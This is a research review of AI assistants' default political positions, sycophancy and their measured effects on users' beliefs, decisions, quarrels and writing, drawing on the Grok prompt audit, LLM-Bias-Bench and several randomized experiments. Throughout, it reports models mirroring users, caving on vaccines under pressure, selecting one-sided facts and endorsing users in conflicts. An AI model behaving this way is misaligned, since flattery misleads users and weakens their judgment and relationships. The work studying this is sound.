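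X's prompt has four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed them one at a time. One is to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for bold and unapologetic). Adding this line to the other three increased claims against abortion and reduced neutral claims and claims in favour. It also widened the gap in Grok's support between anti-abortion posts and opposing posts by about 20 percentage points. Without the line, neither Grok's extra support for anti-abortion posts nor its tendency to contradict opposing ones was statistically significant.

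The quoted wording doesn't mention abortion. X may have wanted only a more sceptical tone, but the effect on this topic was one-sided, perhaps because the model treats support for abortion rights as the mainstream view. The audit covers only one topic and 78 posts, and another language model judged the claims. Even so, because everything else stayed the same, it is strong evidence that a company can shift its assistant's default position by changing a sentence.

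### Positions that give way under argument

Most of these tests record a model's answer to a single prompt, but its position may change during a conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-Bias-Bench, an audit designed to distinguish a model's own positions from those it adopts to agree with the user. It covers 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, such as that Brazil should decriminalize abortion or that vaccines are safe.

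For each claim, Claude Opus 4.6 plays three users: one who is undecided, one who agrees and one who disagrees. Each user has two five-round conversations with the model being tested. In one, the user keeps asking for the model's opinion, with growing insistence. In the other, the user debates the claim without ever asking for an opinion, and users who hold a view argue for it more and more forcefully. Another model then reads the conversation and judges whether the final reply agrees with the claim, disagrees, stays neutral or refuses.

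The benchmark compares the three verdicts. If the model takes the same side with all three users, or with two of them while staying neutral or refusing with the third, it has a position. If it agrees with the claim when the user does and disagrees with the claim when the user does, it is mirroring. The table shows the percentage of the 38 claims in each category for seven of the 13 models. On the remaining claims, the models gave inconsistent, neutral or contrarian answers, or refused to answer.

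| Model | Position, when asked | Position, in debate | Mirroring, when asked | Mirroring, in debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 61 | 5 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 55 | 61 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 55 | 24 | 37 |
| Grok 4.2 | 45 | 26 | 45 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 21 | 55 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 11 | 21 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 3 | 34 | 95 |

Across all 13 models, the median rate of mirroring was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they debated. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 mostly kept their positions. When asked directly, nearly all the large models upheld claims such as "the Earth is round" and "homeopathy doesn't work", but their views on euthanasia and online betting mostly mirrored the user's. In debate, some models also gave way on vaccines, climate change and evolution.

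As in Bisbee and colleagues' study, these rates are probably higher than ordinary users would produce. Some of the concessions may be warranted, though those on vaccines are hard to justify. The verdicts are also coarse, because a reply that ends by agreeing with a hardliner counts as mirroring even if it is much milder than the hardliner's own view. These results and Burn-Murdoch's can therefore both be true.

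The label "mirroring" also hides many defaults, because it is assigned without regard to what a model tells undecided users. A model that supports decriminalizing abortion whenever the user has no view, but yields to a user who firmly opposes it, counts as mirroring even though it also has a shared default. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found the same combination in environmental attitudes. How strongly models favoured sustainability had no systematic relation to their origin or size, but their answers shifted toward whatever ideology the user stated.

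Suppose an assistant's default on the congestion charge is 0.6, the owner is at 0.2 and the cyclist is at 0.8. The assistant mirrors each of them a little, giving the owner an answer at 0.45 and the cyclist one at 0.7. If each moves a fifth of the way towards the answer they receive, they end at 0.25 and 0.78, and the gap between them falls from 0.6 to 0.53. Without mirroring, it would have fallen to 0.48, so here mirroring weakens convergence but doesn't reverse it. An audit that checked only whether the answers differed would correctly report sycophancy, and one that checked only the average answer would correctly report a lean in favour of the charge.

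### What the centre represents

Burn-Murdoch argues that the dynamics of language models push them toward "objective reality", and also describes their answers as moderate and in line with experts. Accuracy, moderation and agreement with experts are different things, and any shared position could also be the majority view, the status quo or a company's choice. The difference matters most when an assistant succeeds in bringing people together.

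Answers to factual questions should be judged by whether they are true, and the truth often lies at one end of the scale. The blog From Arse to Elbow quotes Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. Pulling people toward rejecting such claims is good, though it isn't moderate in any useful sense. Expert opinion is usually the best available guide to the truth, and models probably get most of their accuracy from it, but they also inherit its mistakes. The blogger warns that some fringe opinions turn out to be right. That is a reason for assistants to report how strong the evidence is, but it doesn't justify treating every fringe claim as an open question.

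Expertise in transport gives nobody special authority on questions of value, such as what drivers owe cyclists. The majority view is one possible standard for these questions, but models don't reliably follow it. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults and found that most of the models gave more weight than the sample did to the moral concerns that liberals emphasize, and less to those that conservatives emphasize. The gap grew as models became more capable, although the samples were small and the results preliminary. Matching the majority wouldn't be neutral either, since majorities differ between countries and have often been unjust.

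Any slant that remains is largely the company's choice, whether deliberate or not. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because even a balanced answer has to emphasize some things over others. He would rather have regulators prevent monopolies than impose a standard of neutrality, much as democracies protect a free press without requiring newspapers to be neutral. Preventing monopolies would help only to the extent that companies' models differ, and they seem to differ very little on the status quo, for example.

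Most policy questions mix facts and values. If the assistant recommends the charge to both residents, the recommendation could rest on a sound traffic forecast, on how the company weighs drivers' time against children's asthma, or on the fact that the city already has a charge. A test that scores only the recommendation gives the same result in all three cases.

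## Experiments on what people believe and decide after a conversation

Researchers test whether an assistant's answers change people's minds by randomly assigning people to talk to different versions of a chatbot, then comparing what they believe or choose afterwards.

How to interpret an experiment's result depends on which groups it compares. If one group talks to an ordinary chatbot and another talks to none, the difference between them is the effect of using the chatbot. If one group talks to a chatbot that flatters them and another to one that challenges them, the difference could come entirely from the challenge.

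### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The broadest experiment of this kind is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. In March 2026 they had 1,510 American adults each make 10 decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Most decisions involved real money. They took the set from an earlier study, so they could not pick decisions to suit a particular result.

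Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to go straight to the decision, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to a chatbot with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chats lasted about three minutes and opened with a message stating the participant's leaning.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, and a comparison with 102 other models suggests this is fairly typical. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77%.

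Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They expressed it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices vary, so they could combine decisions measured in dollars, hours and percentages.

| Condition | Gap between the two sides | Change from no chat | Share of the gap that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
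| No chat | 1.028 | | 1.00 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.812 | −0.216 | 0.79 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 0.995 | −0.033 | 0.97 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though most of its arguments supported what people already wanted to do. The more sycophantic one changed the gap by 0.033, which is well within the margin of error. So the extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence but didn't push people further apart.

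With the ordinary chatbot, the two sides moved toward each other by similar amounts, 0.113 and 0.103. The average answer may still have shifted in individual decisions. One side might represent generosity in one task and optimism about the stock market in another, so these shifts could cancel out across the 30 decisions.

The estimates pointed to convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions, and 10 of those estimates were at least marginally significant. Divergence was marginally significant in only one decision, how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

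The main figure is probably somewhat too high. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, in which most people follow their leaning, so almost anything that disturbs those choices brings the two sides closer. When the researchers replaced them with a measure of how sure people were, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap from 0.874 to 0.733, a reduction of about 16%.

Both figures are close to the 80% weight that Burn-Murdoch gave to people's opening positions in the *Financial Times* analysis. That makes his assumption look less arbitrary than his critics suggested, but he applied it to political beliefs, and very few of these decisions were political.

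Conlon and Schwardmann report convergence across all types of decision, but I think the evidence is too weak to tell whether it occurs in moral ones. On the adjusted measure, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.159 in non-moral decisions and by 0.070 in moral ones. Those two figures don't differ significantly from each other, but 0.070 doesn't differ significantly from zero either. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap in moral decisions grew by 0.077, which could also be chance. The eight moral decisions covered matters such as sharing small sums with strangers, carbon offsets and public health spending, so they provide little evidence about abortion or immigration.

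Most experts did not predict the overall result. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related subjects, 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the two sides' choices apart, and only 10% expected convergence at least as large as what happened. Most of those who predicted convergence seem to have expected flattery to backfire, since they also predicted that more of it would bring people closer together, but the opposite happened. The survey raised the subject of sycophancy just before asking for predictions, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that this may have made the forecasts more pessimistic.

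After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people made much the same choices but felt surer of their side. Participants rated how sure they were that the right decision lay on one side rather than the other, and the two camps' ratings ended up 0.12 standard deviations further apart than without a chat, widening the gap by about 15%. They had little reason to feel surer, because in tasks with a right answer the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors no more than the ordinary one did, and possibly less.

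### Whether users discount expected flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot brought people together because it gave them information. It reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. Convergence was also stronger when the chatbot stated more checkable facts or mentioned a number close to the correct one. Convergence wasn't related to how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked, so extra time to think doesn't seem to be the reason. Users also didn't give more weight to arguments against their leaning than to arguments for it. These are correlations within the experiment, because the content of the chats wasn't randomly assigned.

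It is still puzzling that slanted information brought people closer together. The researchers offer a small mathematical model as an explanation. An assistant has its own imperfect estimate of the best answer. It reports this estimate to each user but shifts it toward that user's side, and this shift is the slant. Users know from experience roughly how large the slant usually is, so they subtract it. They then combine the result with their own view, giving the advice a weight w. The distance between two opposed users changes by

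w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Suppose the owner's support for the congestion charge is 30 out of 100 and the cyclist's is 70. The assistant's own estimate is 60, its slant is 10 points and w is 0.25. It tells the owner 50 and the cyclist 70. Both expect a slant of 10, so both work out that its estimate is 60. Each moves a quarter of the way to 60, which puts the owner at 37.5 and the cyclist at 67.5, and the gap between them falls from 40 to 30.

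If the slant is 20 but both still expect 10, the owner ends at 35, the cyclist stays at 70 and the gap falls only to 35. The two would move apart only if the slant exceeded what they expected by more than half the original gap, which is 20 points here. In this model, flattery does no harm if users fully expect it, however large it is.

If people expected exactly as much slant as the ordinary chatbot had, the formula and the experiment's figures imply that they gave its advice a weight of about 0.21. The more sycophantic chatbot's slant would then have exceeded their expectations by about 0.44 standard deviations. For views to diverge, the excess would have had to reach 0.51, so a slightly stronger instruction might have produced divergence.

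As evidence for discounting, Conlon and Schwardmann cite a difference between users with the ordinary chatbot: people who use AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for everyone else. They attribute this to occasional users underestimating the flattery. If that were the reason, the formula predicts the same difference with the more sycophantic chatbot, but both groups converged by 0.03 with it.

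I think a simpler explanation fits better, that frequent users give the advice more weight. That would increase convergence with the ordinary chatbot but make almost no difference with the more sycophantic one, because its bias towards each user's own view nearly cancelled its tendency to bring views together. The estimates are too noisy to rule out that frequent users discount this bias, and another result supports that explanation. People who use AI for personal advice still converged with the more sycophantic chatbot, by 0.11, while the others didn't.

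The discounting model seems to contradict the one by Chandra and colleagues, in which a perfectly rational user spirals into a false belief. Users in both models learn by the same rule, so the different results must come from other assumptions, including how much slant users expect. In the basic version of Chandra and colleagues' model, the user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so the expected slant is zero.

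The models also differ in how sycophancy affects information. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the assistant's message always contains its honest estimate, and a user who knows the usual slant can recover it. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot chooses which facts to report, and users can't recover the omitted facts by correcting for the slant. This helps explain why even warned users sometimes spiralled. Real assistants are probably closer to the second model, but they are only partly selective, because the ordinary chatbot in the experiment still devoted 38% of its considerations to the other side.

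The spiral also takes time. Chandra and colleagues simulated 100 rounds on a single question, while these participants exchanged about nine messages before moving on to a new decision. So the experiment is good evidence that ordinary users don't spiral within a few minutes, but it doesn't test weeks of talk about one idea. It also doesn't show whether undecided people split into camps, because it required everyone to state a leaning first.

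Some evidence of harm comes from the kind of task that the spiral describes. An experiment by Batista and Griffiths, cited by Conlon and Schwardmann, suggests that using AI can strengthen confirmation bias in a classic puzzle where people try to discover a hidden rule.

### Political attitudes

The main evidence on political attitudes comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, split fairly evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a second with one instructed to question them, and a third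 with an unmodified GPT-4o. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. If people on both sides of an issue become more extreme, their views move further apart, which is the divergence most of the experts predicted. The sycophantic chatbots also increased people's belief that they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

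Conlon and Schwardmann report that the unmodified models, which are the best guide to ordinary use, had no effect on attitudes. They say the modified chatbots only "sometimes" changed attitudes, which is more cautious than the study's own abstract. With groups of a few hundred people, the study might not have detected an effect as small as the convergence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which was about a tenth of a standard deviation on each side. Neither study found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people's views apart.

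The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots give facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts accounted for the rise in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of arguments on the user's side predicted people's choices better than flattery did. These results suggest that making an assistant less gushing would do little to prevent divergence if it still selected facts to suit the user, and that audits of tone may miss the part of sycophancy that changes people's views.

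Rathje and colleagues also found that participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This fits poorly with the discounting account, because people who think a source is unbiased have no reason to discount what it tells them. They might discount flattery without realizing it, but the simplest reading is that many users take an agreeable chatbot at face value, as the user does in the basic spiral model.

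A chatbot that disagrees with people can apparently change their minds even when they distrust it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants trusted an opposing chatbot less than the two alternatives, one of which reinforced their views, but the opposing chatbot shifted their opinions more. Disagreement may not persuade everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed easier to persuade, while some with extreme views appeared to hold them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. This pattern comes from reading the conversations and still needs to be tested. If it holds, a chatbot that challenges everyone could narrow the average gap between two camps while leaving their most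 committed members at least as far apart as before.

### Personal quarrels

The most worrying results come from a study of personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reported three experiments with 2,405 people. The 2025 preprint describes two of them in detail.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. The conflicts came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed what the person had done or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds.

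With the imagined conflicts, people who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing or changing their behaviour. With their own conflicts, the differences were 1.04 and 0.49 points. The effects were probably smaller there because people know much more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does.

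The Decoder reports that, in the published version, 75% of participants who had talked to the non-sycophantic chatbot apologized or admitted fault in an open letter to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the sycophantic one.

The two experiments in the preprint compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that challenged people, and neither included a group that received no advice. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less willing to apologize, the other may have made them more willing, or both. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that sycophantic advice can make people less likely to apologize, but the experiments show this only in comparison with advice that challenges them.

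The result still matters despite the choice of comparison, because Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do. People who discuss a quarrel with an ordinary assistant are therefore probably missing a benefit of talking to a more critical one, even if they end up no worse off than if they had asked nobody.

The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This omission is hard to correct in a quarrel because the assistant has only the user's side of the story and, unlike with a tax question, no independent facts to look up. That difference may explain why information might bring people together in economic decisions but not in quarrels.

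Only one party to each conflict took part, so the study doesn't directly measure divergence. If both parties consulted an agreeable assistant, each would probably become more convinced that they were right, but nobody has tested this.

According to the study's abstract in *Science*, 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American also reported the figure as a percentage, but it is probably in percentage points. The preprint's main chart gives each model's difference from a human rate of 39%, with an average difference of 47. For the Reddit cases, the same chart gives differences from a human rate of zero, so they can't be relative increases. If the human rate is still 39% in the published version, a 49-point difference means the models endorsed users' actions about 88% of the time, while a 49% relative increase would mean about 58%.

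### Why the results seem to conflict

The table compares the three main studies.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | No chat | Choices, mostly economic | Gap narrowed | No clear change |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | Political attitudes and certainty | No effect | More extreme and certain |
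| Cheng and colleagues | Critical chatbot | Views of a personal quarrel | Not tested separately | More sure of being right, less willing to make amends |

Part of the conflict comes from the comparison groups. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the people who didn't chat and compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that the gap was 23% larger with the more sycophantic one (0.995 versus 0.812). They could then have concluded that sycophancy divides people, which is true of making an assistant more sycophantic but false of using an ordinary one.

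This can't explain the political results, because Rathje and colleagues had a neutral control group and their sycophantic chatbots still made attitudes more extreme. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Rathje and colleagues' participants rated their attitudes and certainty, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns choices. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured confidence, their more sycophantic chatbot also pushed the two sides apart. People may report feeling surer without acting differently, at least when they have money at stake.

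The effect probably also depends on the topic. Few people have thought much about how long to keep fishing for a better catch, which was one of the 30 decisions, so a chatbot can easily tell them something new. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, and an ordinary chatbot may have little to add. The congestion charge raises both kinds of question, so an assistant could plausibly bring the owner and the cyclist closer on how much traffic it would remove but have much less effect on whether they think it is fair.

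The experiments also differ in how sycophantic their chatbots were. Conlon and Schwardmann's modified chatbot was more one-sided than any of the 102 models they checked, and Rathje and colleagues had to instruct theirs to validate people before attitudes moved. The evidence of harm on economic and political questions therefore comes from chatbots that are more sycophantic than what most people use. For personal quarrels, however, the sycophantic chatbot behaved much like assistants already on the market.

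### Influence in both directions

In these experiments, the researchers set how the chatbot should behave and measured only the person. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured both the person and the chatbot in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, and found that people also influence chatbots. They asked each of 266 Americans a controversial question, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a fixed statement against their own view. The other two groups spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the participants. For one of these groups, GPT-4o also had a profile of the person's age, job, education, related opinions and initial answer.

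| Group | Average change in the person's rating | Average change in the chatbot's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The ratings are on a five-point scale. The first column shows that people's ratings changed, but neither chatbot changed them significantly more than a fixed statement did. This is a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that people's opinions barely shifted. The averages ignore direction, so they include people who moved away from the chatbot's view and people who simply answered a little differently the second time.

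The chatbots changed their positions more than the people did, usually moving toward the person's view. With the standard chatbot, the average distance between person and chatbot fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. The researchers call this over-alignment and connect it with sycophancy. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot drifted from the position it was instructed to start with back toward a balanced default as the conversation went on. On average it ended closer to neutral and didn't switch sides, which fits both explanations. Testing a chatbot with the same instructions but an unrelated conversation would have helped to distinguish them.

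Either way, an instruction to challenge users seems to wear off, which could limit the benefit of disagreeable chatbots in longer conversations. Personalization may make it wear off faster, though the difference between the two chatbots was small. Among messages from people, about 40% of personal stories changed the chatbot's position, compared with 41% of logical arguments and 40% of emotional appeals. These figures don't really support the researchers' claim that personal stories were the most likely to change a position, which would fit Kelley and Riedl's finding about personal experience.

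Participants noticed only part of the chatbot's shift, and they didn't rate the personalized version as more sycophantic than the standard one. This also counts against the idea that users discount flattery accurately, because they can't correct for the part of the shift they don't notice.

### Chatbots designed to reduce partisan hostility

Two trials published in 2026 aimed instead to make partisans less hostile to each other, whether or not their opinions changed. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or by writing an essay alone. Overall, the chatbot did no better than the essay at reducing hostility. Chatbot users moved further toward the other side's position than essay writers did when they argued for their own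 view, but not when they argued against it. Only 58 participants wrote essays, so these comparisons are imprecise.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk to chatbots that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline was a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed, which is close to an assistant that mirrors its user. The researchers measured hostility as the gap in warmth toward the two parties, which averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Compared with the baseline, this gap fell 5.3 points when a chatbot from the other party agreed with the participant and 3.1 points when one from their own party disagreed. The second drop occurred mainly because people felt cooler toward their own party.

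Hostility fell, but participants' own positions on the issue didn't change, so their views didn't converge. When Kim and colleagues surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, the differences in hostility between the groups were no longer significant. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices right after each chat, so the convergence they found could fade just as quickly. Only longer studies, such as an eight-week field experiment, can show whether effects last or build up.

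## Experiments on writing with an assistant

People also use assistants to draft or polish text for others to read. The effects of this use need separate evidence, because an assistant can change what people publish without changing what they believe. The two residents' letters to the council, for example, could be milder or more forceful than their views. Such letters can still change beliefs, either by persuading readers or because the writers come to agree with what they signed.

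### Better texts, narrower collections

Two early experiments found that AI help can make different people's writing more alike, and the second found that it can also improve the individual texts. Padmakumar and He (2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on people's feedback. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), writing with InstructGPT made different authors' essays more similar and reduced the variety of both words and content. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But the stories resembled one another more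 than unaided writers' stories did. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the range of stories narrows for everyone.

More recent work measures how much individual style writers lose when an assistant rewrites their text. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained software to recognize writers from texts that predate generative AI. They then had a small version of Alibaba's Qwen rewrite other messages by the same people to make them clearer and more professional. The table shows how often the software still identified the right writer.

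| Kind of writing | Authors | Original messages | Rewritten messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o Mini and Gemini Flash had similar effects on blogs and emails. The news articles are an exception because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which the software could still recognize after the rewrite. So the rewriting removed much of people's style but kept their subject matter. A conventional grammar checker lowered the software's score on the blogs by only 15 points. These figures are for software, and a friend might recognize who wrote a rewritten message from what it mentions.

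Editing an AI draft by hand restores only part of a writer's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants' edited drafts were closer in style to their own unaided writing than to other participants' unaided writing, but they were closer still, by more than a standard deviation, to other participants' edited drafts.

Writers can also converge on the style of one culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles.

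It is less clear that published writing as a whole is narrowing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found that the vocabulary of papers at a large computing conference had become more varied. But vocabulary is a weak test, because content can become more alike while vocabulary stays varied, as happened with Olmo 3's answers during training.

### Neutral essays and forceful paragraphs

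AI help can also change which side a text takes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o Mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including some who generated none. The rest were heavy users.

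The study is best known for finding that the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. GPT-4o judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The increase is relative, so if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be. The figure doesn't measure how many people changed their position.

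The AI may also not have caused the whole increase. The researchers randomly assigned access to it, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view may have been more likely both to let the AI write for them and to end up with a neutral essay. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their opinions. But they didn't ask participants for their views on money and happiness before the writing task, so they couldn't compare the essays with those views. They do have evidence that the essays lost the writers' voices. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. Their essays were also more alike in meaning, while the light users' essays were about as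 varied as those written without AI.

A much larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI made writers seem more opinionated. In it, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political statements from a pool of 100, rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

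About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more politically extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, as well as friendlier and less angry. Ratings varied less between writers on 22 of the 29 measures, partly because AI help changed ratings most for weaker writers. People who disagree could therefore seem further apart on an issue even though they sound more alike.

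I think the two studies' results differ mainly because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, while Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could ask for an essay without stating a view. Those who did so would get the model's default answer, which on a question like theirs is probably that it depends. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the two residents would get noncommittal letters if they asked only for a letter about the congestion charge, but forceful letters on opposite sides if they stated their views.

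Writers in the British study generally disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme. But in a follow-up, warning writers that it might do so didn't change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't reliably reduce the exaggeration. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the model generated several drafts and reward models picked the one that would give an impression closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. But the share of writers who preferred the AI version also fell, from 59% to 49%, probably because the chosen drafts seemed less confident and less clear. A company that trained its assistant on writers' approval would therefore have a reason to leave the exaggeration in.

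The exaggeration also seems to affect readers. In an experiment with 7,996 people, AI paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale toward the paragraph's side than human paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant for those in which it had changed this little.

### Edits by AI and edits by people

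People might avoid some of these effects by writing first and using AI only to edit. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their essay after getting an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the AI revisions with the students' own.

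The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions. The AI revisions changed it more, mostly in the same direction, and produced essays unlike any of the students'. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, which made the essays less personal. The researchers also say that the AI revisions moved essays toward support for self-driving cars, but they base this on selected examples rather than a count.

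The paper's claim that even minimal edits cause large shifts is misleading. The instruction it calls minimal was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. On one measure, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini changed essays by 0.24 to 0.35 under that instruction, but by only 0.04 to 0.05 when asked to revise for grammar. But a grammar edit could still reverse a claim. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude's version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

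To check whether professionals are more careful when their reputation is at stake, Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 human reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with 9,000 reviews that a detector had classed as AI-written. Both sets covered the same papers. The AI reviews mentioned clarity less often and reproducibility much more often. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, a difference of 0.3 points rather than the full point reported in the study's abstract. The reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, but the results suggest that a shared default can influence which research gets published.

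### From writing to belief

Other experiments have tested whether people come to believe what an assistant helps them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 Americans write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and the researchers had configured the model to favor either a positive or a negative answer.

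At first, GPT-3 didn't keep to its assigned side when a writer argued strongly for the other. Its suggestions followed the writer's view instead, so the researchers had to insert a hidden reminder of the assigned side before the writer's latest sentence.

Participants who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for that side, a difference of about half a standard deviation in the opinions they expressed. In a survey afterwards, their own attitudes had shifted less, by 0.22 standard deviations with the assistant favourable to social media and 0.19 with the critical one. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. So some, but probably less than half, of the change in writing carried over into stated beliefs.

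Haste doesn't fully explain the change in writing. People who finished quickly followed the assistant more, but those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still moved toward its view by about a third of a standard deviation.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two experiments published in 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Suggestions in favour of testing shifted writers' attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with those of people who wrote unaided, probably a larger effect than in the 2023 study. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

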